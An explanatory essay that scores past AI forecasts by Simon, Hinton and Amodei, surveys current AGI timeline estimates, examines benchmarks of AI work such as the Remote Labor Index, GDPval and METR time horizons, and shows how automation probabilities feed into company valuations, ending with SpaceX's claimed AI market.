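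*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is by the forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In the surveys it reports, Anthropic employees' estimates of the speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times within seven months. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate it. Even so, 4 times is between Redwood's milestones for June and September, and twice what Redwood itself expected for early 2027. This makes Anthropic's prediction more credible than it looked in late 2025. But 4 times is still far below the speed-up at which the update estimates AI could take over all of a company's coding, which is about 20 times.

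METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a more formal attempt. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects. Each participant said what they would predict about the pace of AI and its effects on society if certain hypothetical results came in. The answers show which evidence would change a sceptic's mind, and by how much.

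It is uncertain whether people are good at such conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Each milestone also tests only part of the broader claim. A tenfold speed-up in coding would be strong evidence about software, but weak evidence about whether robots will be able, or legally allowed, to bathe patients.

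### Four dated predictions

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines able to do any work people can do "within twenty years" | 1985 | Missed | Very little |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Five-year version missed, ten-year version arguable; radiologists more numerous | Whether he meant reading images or the whole job |
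| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months, perhaps nearly all within a year | September 2025 and March 2026 | First part probably missed | Whose code, and which code |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open | The probability, the baseline and the cause |

Simon's earlier remark about the "visible future" had no deadline, but his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* set one of twenty years. In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all, even though chess was one of the things computers did best. Simon's passage first appeared in a 1960 essay, so the deadline may really have been 1980, which he also missed. People who quote the passage usually leave out the next part, where Simon expected humans to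 keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. He was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by then, but he did not predict that human jobs would disappear.

Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding, "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists.

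The advice was bad. In an interview for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer said the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55%, though one famous hospital may not be typical. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Demand for scans rose, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Gans.

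The prediction itself is harder to score. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. AI soon succeeded on one narrow task, when a 2017 model detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most such models look for a single condition in a single type of image. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found that the best general-purpose AI model got 30% of difficult cases right, compared with 83% for qualified radiologists.

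Then, in September 2026, with the ten years almost up, researchers at Alibaba and a Chinese university hospital published RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), they had the model and 26 radiologists read the CT scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better than 23 of the radiologists, and the other three, all senior, did only slightly better than RADAR. The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast came true if he meant the typical radiologist and if abdominal CT scans are a fair sample, but not if he meant the best radiologists or every kind of image.

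Some of the evidence people use against Hinton concerns a different occupation. The commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones and O'Donnell, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results.

Gans argues that because radiology was clearly at risk and survived, people should be more confident that AI will not displace them. Herpfer qualifies this by saying that the job will not go away "until AI is fully able to do the entirety of all the tasks".

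Amodei's prediction about code had a much earlier deadline. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true by September 2025, but called the situation "somewhat complicated". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) simply marks it as missed. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought Amodei was probably wrong but would not have been surprised if the true figure was pretty high.

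Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code can't be settled because he did not specify whether he meant all the code in the world or the code at companies like his own, or whether throwaway scripts count as much as code that goes into a product. Redwood thought that AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff kept, and a larger share of their throwaway scripts. But employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster, so even a 90% share might overstate how much AI contributes. Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by about March 2026, and because he said "may", no result could prove him wrong.

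The deadline for his warning about entry-level jobs is May 2030. The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, but a fair test would also need a way to identify the cause, since American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. "Half of all entry-level jobs" needs a baseline as well. If employers stopped hiring beginners but dismissed nobody, jobs could disappear without anyone losing one. Payroll data on young workers already show a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

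### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

The AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were Hinton's prediction, Amodei's about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

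In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In October he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

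| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
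| AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd acknowledges his mistakes. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. His forecasts for the two tests were well above his panel's average but still far too low. His forecast that leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

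The two verdicts on company leaders differ mainly because they treat late predictions in different ways. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss. Todd asks how late it was, and finds that people would have done well to assume that anything leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That estimate is good enough for planning, but it comes from short-range predictions. It would be risky to multiply Sutskever's "three, five, maybe ten years" by the same factor and expect the answer by 2055.

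"Almost everyone" is also slightly too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. Respondents were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They did much better than Todd's panel on the same mathematics test, so it was possible to foresee progress. But every error in these examples was an underestimate.

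### What forecasters expect now

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. On the same assumption, experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert would reach even odds in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from many people. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

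The panel's near-term forecasts are starting to look cautious. METR measures the longest software task an AI model can complete with 80% success, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037.

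Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, defines general AI by specific tests instead of a vote. Among other things, a system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. For much of 2025 the median forecast was in the early 2030s, almost two decades before the panel's date. The different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests without outperforming top professionals in every office occupation.

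AI leaders are even more optimistic. Gizmodo quotes Altman as saying that AGI will "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. Forecasters have moved closer to the leaders' view. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* cited an earlier survey in which the median superforecaster's date for AGI was 2081. The surveys' definitions of AGI may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a change of more than thirty years. The spring survey closed before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so its dates may already be too late.

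### From benchmarks and revenue to all work

People who forecast AI's test scores well have shown that they understand how fast its abilities are growing. Their views on whether AI will do every mental task humans can do therefore deserve more weight than the views of people whom the scores surprised. Their record is a weaker reason to trust them about physical work, and weaker still about whether anyone will use AI for all work.

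Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, illustrates how uneven a forecasting record can be. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed account of what 2026 would look like. He correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then AI agents. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as he described. The technical forecasts in AI 2027, which he later wrote with others, are roughly on track, but the scenario's prediction that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026 has not come true.

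Nardo argues that capabilities follow trends that people can extend on a graph, while politics, culture and the economy do not. The use reading and the no-paid-work reading depend heavily on these less predictable factors, including what customers accept and what the law requires. Hinton likewise came much closer in predicting what machines could do with an image than what hospitals would do with their radiologists.

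Revenue is better evidence of use than a test score, because customers have to find the product worth paying for. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.17% of the $60 trillion that Mechanize's founders estimate the world's workers earn. If AI did the work much more cheaply than people, its share of the work could be several times its share of the money and still be small. A correct forecast of that revenue therefore tests only the earliest stage of progress toward full automation.

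The same forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics predicted employment well. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or jobs by now, and there have been none. Anyone who had seen the mathematics results in advance and expected them to lead to mass unemployment by late 2026 would have been wrong.

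## What tests of AI systems show about the range of human work

Researchers cannot test AI on all the work that people do, so they use samples. Scores have risen fast. In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, and by November 2026 the best score on the same test was 41.3%. How far these results apply to other human work depends on how the researchers chose their samples. Most samples come from work that people do alone at a computer, with clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade.

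### Freelance projects

The 41.3% is a score on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues hired 358 freelancers from the website Upwork and bought examples of their past work (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The final set has 240 projects, including games, buildings, product designs and data analyses. Each consists of the brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

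An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the AI passes. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train their systems on them.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out physical work such as local photography, work that graders would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that their grading website could not easily display. They also excluded tutoring and project management, which involve dealing with clients or a team. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they left out.

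In the first results, even the best agent in 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%, so it had mostly managed the cheaper ones. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some systems delivered eight seconds of video when the brief required eight minutes.

Scores then climbed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The testers had also improved the software that gives a model its tools, so the model may not account for the whole gain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On 230 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by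 about six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the jump. A client would still reject nearly six in ten of the model's projects, and someone would have to check every project to identify them.

### Office tasks

OpenAI built a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from more ordinary office jobs. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From the occupations in each sector in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, OpenAI chose those with the largest total wages. An OpenAI model decided which tasks counted as digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year, a sixth of what Mechanize's founders say all American workers earn.

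Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each requiring a product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared the AI's product with a human expert's, and were not supposed to know which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included the name "Grok".

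The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Two equally good workers would each win about half the time, or slightly less if some comparisons were ties, so the model was already close to parity on these tasks. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

Yet in the same month the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5%, even though GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both it and GDPval. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. GDPval provides all the necessary background, whereas office workers often have to find out what their boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the background, performance fell. Remote Labor Index projects are also longer, at 29 hours on average, and many need video, sound or three-dimensional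 models. Anyone who quotes only one of these figures as the share of work AI can do should have a reason for leaving out the other.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time on GDPval and 94% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The second figure is probably higher partly because the AI's work was so bad, since people easily agree that a corrupted file is unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

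### The length of task AI can finish

In the spring 2026 survey, people forecast METR's 80% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the measure with a lower success rate, 50%. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The length measures difficulty, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

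METR pays specialists to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then runs each AI system on each task six times and fits a curve:

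ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter. If β were 0.6, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

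Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time at four months. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes underestimating the pace in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for an Anthropic model released two and a half months earlier.

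The 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66. The suite contained few long tasks, and the best systems could already complete nearly all of its tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

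The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

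METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The tasks in its tests are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a colleague who knows it well. METR also expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all paid work.

### Easy questions and difficult judgements

AI models' abilities are very uneven, which average scores don't show. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. The team built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models make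 mistakes in ordinary use. But unsupervised work requires the consistency that Narayanan stresses, which a single try can't measure.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) counts such mistakes by kind, before and after putting a model in an agent loop that lets it work in several steps. The loop cut several kinds of mistake by about a fifth. For example, misidentified objects and people fell from 181 to 147. But the loop barely reduced the number of times models mistook things that only overlap in a picture for things that line up in space, from 102 to 101.

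On one measure of research judgement, AI is already ahead of experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) sets eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a person or a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill makes no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Other developers' models are probably not far behind, since this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

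METR got a very different result in November, when it updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The two findings are compatible because researchers can measure how much computing power an experimental programme used, but somebody has to judge whether a new evaluation is worth having.

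### Physical work

The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and METR's software tasks all leave out physical work. The rapid gains on them are therefore evidence that AI will do everything humans can do mentally, but hardly any evidence that it will do the physical work too. That gap is large, because physical work is a main reason Richmond's framework puts 46% of American jobs in the category of less immediate change.

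Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 39.4%. The result is striking because Anthropic sells its models mainly for coding and office work.

But Anthropic ran the test itself, and success in a simulated room is weak evidence of success in a real one. In a kitchen, plates are wet, bags change shape when lifted, and a child may walk into the robot's path. Engineers can model some of this, but a controller that works in their model often fails on a machine with worn joints and a dirty camera. A robot that mistook overlap for alignment would also fail to put a plug into a socket.

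A factory manager deciding whether to buy robots would want to know how many hours they run before someone has to step in, how many parts they spoil and what they cost to maintain. A household would want to know whether the robot can load a dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen. A score in simulation doesn't show any of this, so the claim that AI will soon do *all* work, including plumbing and nursing, has far less evidence behind it than the claim about office work.

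### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

The scores developers report for their own models show little sign of inflation, although developers have an interest in high scores and choose which tests to publish. OpenAI's GDPval paper ranked a rival's model first. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes an office-automation test on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher. The Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5, close to the 17.9% Anthropic reported for that model's successor, Fable 5.1.

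Comparing scores across companies' announcements requires more care. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Anthropic lists the same model at 79.5% on part of OSWorld 2.1. The tests differ, so the gap doesn't show that either company is wrong.

AI does noticeably worse when it is tested on an actual job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One small employer is a narrow sample, but its staff know what they need, whereas the graders of a public test can only guess.

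OpenAI's figures on its own research are also less favorable than the results of many public tests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. A second report under the same title, published in November, gave more detailed measurements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. The September description can be true of some tasks even though agents failed to complete more than half of these much shorter ones without help.

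Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such internal data to argue that public tests badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates from other test scores that the best models on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

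The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, so the ratio of 133 makes the gap look larger than METR's measurements do. METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, a little over three hours, is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the internal data may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers request are impossible, no system could reach 80% success at any length. Even so, a gap this large suggests that tidy tests considerably overstate what AI can do.

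| Test | Who was responsible | Result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed it; Anthropic reported this score | 41.3% of projects (Fable 5.2) | Clients, teamwork, physical work |
| GDPval | OpenAI designed, ran and reported it | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | Conversation, unstated background, physical work |
| Time horizons | METR designed, ran and reported them | About 12 hours at 50% success, range 5.3 to 66 (Opus 4.6) | Work that a computer can't score |
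| *Humanity's First Exam* | Google researchers designed, ran and reported it | 86% when models had to be consistent | Long tasks |
| *TasteVal* | Jaffe and Sherburn designed and reported it | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency (Opus 5.5) | Research outside AI |
| RoboDojo Sim | Anthropic ran it and reported the scores | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) | Real robots |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI supplied the tasks; Hong reported the results | None of six models met the standard | Other employers |

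### From "every test" to "every task"

Many people who expect AI to do everything reason from results like these. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI's scores are rising on every test that resembles human work.
2. Those tests are a fair sample of human work.
3. The scores will keep rising until AI matches people.

If all three hold, AI will be able to do every task. The first is nearly true. Anthropic's November table has 14 tests, from protein design to reading charts, and its newest models beat their predecessors on all of them. A company would be reluctant to publicize a test on which its model had got worse, but outsiders' results show the same trend.

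The speed of improvement supports the third premise. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would bring the success rate to about 95% by the end of 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and these come from different models with different software around them, but anyone who expects progress to stall soon has to explain why.

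AI may also be speeding up the research that improves it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect that during 2027 a company would rather keep its AI systems that do research than the best human researchers. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to three times, and Naam complains that outsiders can't check the most compelling evidence because Anthropic made METR redact it.

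Mazeika and colleagues give another reason to expect AI to do a wide range of work. They argue that a system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, so it could learn new jobs as they appeared. But this argument assumes a system that can do all remote work, and the best system still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The premise that the tests are a fair sample of human work is much weaker. Test makers need tasks that they can describe fully, hand over once and grade reliably. Even Anthropic's TASTE, which tests judgement about research proposals, concentrates on cases where human researchers agree, and those researchers still match its answers only 77% of the time. Tests rarely include work that experts disagree about or whose value becomes clear only after years.

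The work missing from these tests is probably harder for AI than the work they include. Developers train models partly by rewarding right answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them, so tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, and that this kind of training works best on such tasks. Scores on them can rise while progress elsewhere is much slower, as METR's results on designing evaluations suggest. An Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate his own job reached a similar view, that the benchmarks all seem to hit the same bottlenecks.

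Faster AI research could narrow this gap, for example by finding better ways to train judgement. It could also keep raising scores on checkable tasks without narrowing the gap. The evidence so far doesn't show which is more likely.

The last few per cent may also be the hardest. Suppose a job has twenty steps, an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing correctly is

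0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Errors need not be fatal, however. If the system noticed and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, each step would in effect succeed 99.5% of the time, and the whole job about 90%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

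Ord asks whether AI systems have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so that their success rate falls exponentially with task length. If so, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Extending the 99% horizon to 12 hours would take about six more doublings, which is two years at one doubling every four months, or three and a half years at one every seven. On this account, near-perfect reliability would arrive a few years after 50% reliability. That is a serious delay for an investor, but it is compatible with the claim that AI will eventually do the work.

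Bad luck on one of many steps explains only some of the failures. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system that fails a task every time probably lacks some ability the task requires, since bad luck is unlikely to stop it on every attempt. Later models have acquired many such abilities in software, but the doubling time for software tasks is no basis for predicting when AI will acquire the abilities needed to manage a team or repair a roof.

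## How the claim enters a company's valuation

Investors can value a company that aims to automate work without deciding whether AI will ever manage a team or repair a roof. They multiply a few guesses, including the chance that the company succeeds.

### From a probability to a price

A simple version of the calculation is

V = (p × s × W × m × k) / (1 + r)^T

V is what the company is worth today, and p is the probability that its technology takes over paid work on a large scale. W is the world's yearly wage bill, and s is the company's revenue from that work as a share of W. The profit margin m is the part of revenue left after costs and taxes. The earnings multiple k is how many years' profit investors will then pay for the company. The yearly return they want is r, and T is how many years they wait.

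Suppose investors see a 10% chance that in ten years the company's annual revenue will equal 2% of a world wage bill of $50 trillion, which is below the roughly $60 trillion that Mechanize's founders estimate. Success would mean revenue of $1 trillion a year. At a 30% margin, the company would make $300 billion in profit, and at 20 times earnings it would be worth $6 trillion. A 10% chance of that outcome has an expected value of $600 billion. Discounting that amount at 10% a year for ten years divides it by about 2.6, which gives a value today of about $230 billion.

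The 2% combines how much human work AI takes over, how cheaply AI does that work and how much of the business goes to this company, so it is not the share of human work that AI does. If AI did 20% of the world's paid work at a fifth of what people had charged, and the company had half the market, its revenue would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of the old wage bill. The replaced labour may be worth much less than today's wages, because in Restrepo's model the cost of computing caps what anyone will pay for the work.

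Governments can change the result too. The 3% tax on model revenue that Amodei suggested in 2025 would take a tenth of the profit at a 30% margin, reducing the $230 billion to about $208 billion.

### Small chances and hidden probabilities

Even a small chance of success can justify a high valuation. If investors put the chance at 1%, the company in the example is still worth $23 billion. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had no product when investors valued it at more than $30 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, a 1.3% chance of success would justify that valuation.

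This reasoning is sound for a fund that owns shares in a hundred companies. But the $230 billion is an average of one outcome with a huge payoff and nine in which, on these assumptions, the shares are worthless. Someone who puts all their savings into the company will probably lose them. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance, although using 3% triples the price.

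Nor can anyone work backwards from the price to the probability. All of these combinations give nearly the same value, with the margin, multiple and required return as before:

| Chance of success | Revenue as a share of world wages | Years to wait | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 10 | $231 billion |
| 10% | 2% | 10 | $231 billion |
| 5% | 4% | 10 | $231 billion |
| 1% | 20% | 10 | $231 billion |
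| 20% | 2% | 17 | $237 billion |

An investor who agrees with the first row expects a business with $100 billion of revenue, about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. That investor need not believe that AI will replace workers on a large scale. An investor who agrees with the fourth row thinks the company will almost certainly fail but might take in a fifth of the world's wages. Both could buy the same shares at the same price. A commentator who cites a high share price as proof that "the market believes" in full automation is therefore guessing which row the buyers had in mind.

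Some investors leave the probability out and demand a higher return instead. In the example, an investor who treats success as certain but demands about 38.5% a year instead of 10% arrives at the same $231 billion. These investors' spreadsheets contain no probability, so outsiders have an even harder time finding out what they believe.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, so the shares it filed to sell to the public that May included a stake in an AI developer. SpaceX told investors it believed it had found the largest addressable market "in human history". An addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it won every customer it could serve. The market sizes below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the revenue for each business comes from *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000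 TAM*, published by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

| Business | Claimed market | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | $4.09 billion |
| Satellite internet and mobile | $1.6 trillion | $11.39 billion |
| AI | $26.5 trillion | $3.20 billion |
| Total | $28.5 trillion | $18.67 billion |

The market SpaceX claims is about 1,500 times its revenue. AI makes up 93% of that market, as Bloomberg Government noted in *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), but only 17% of SpaceX's revenue. Within AI, SpaceX counts $2.4 trillion for computing infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions, $600 billion for digital advertising and $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning AI that businesses use. Enterprise applications are four-fifths of the whole claimed market, but by Cape Fear's account SpaceX earns almost nothing from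 them yet.

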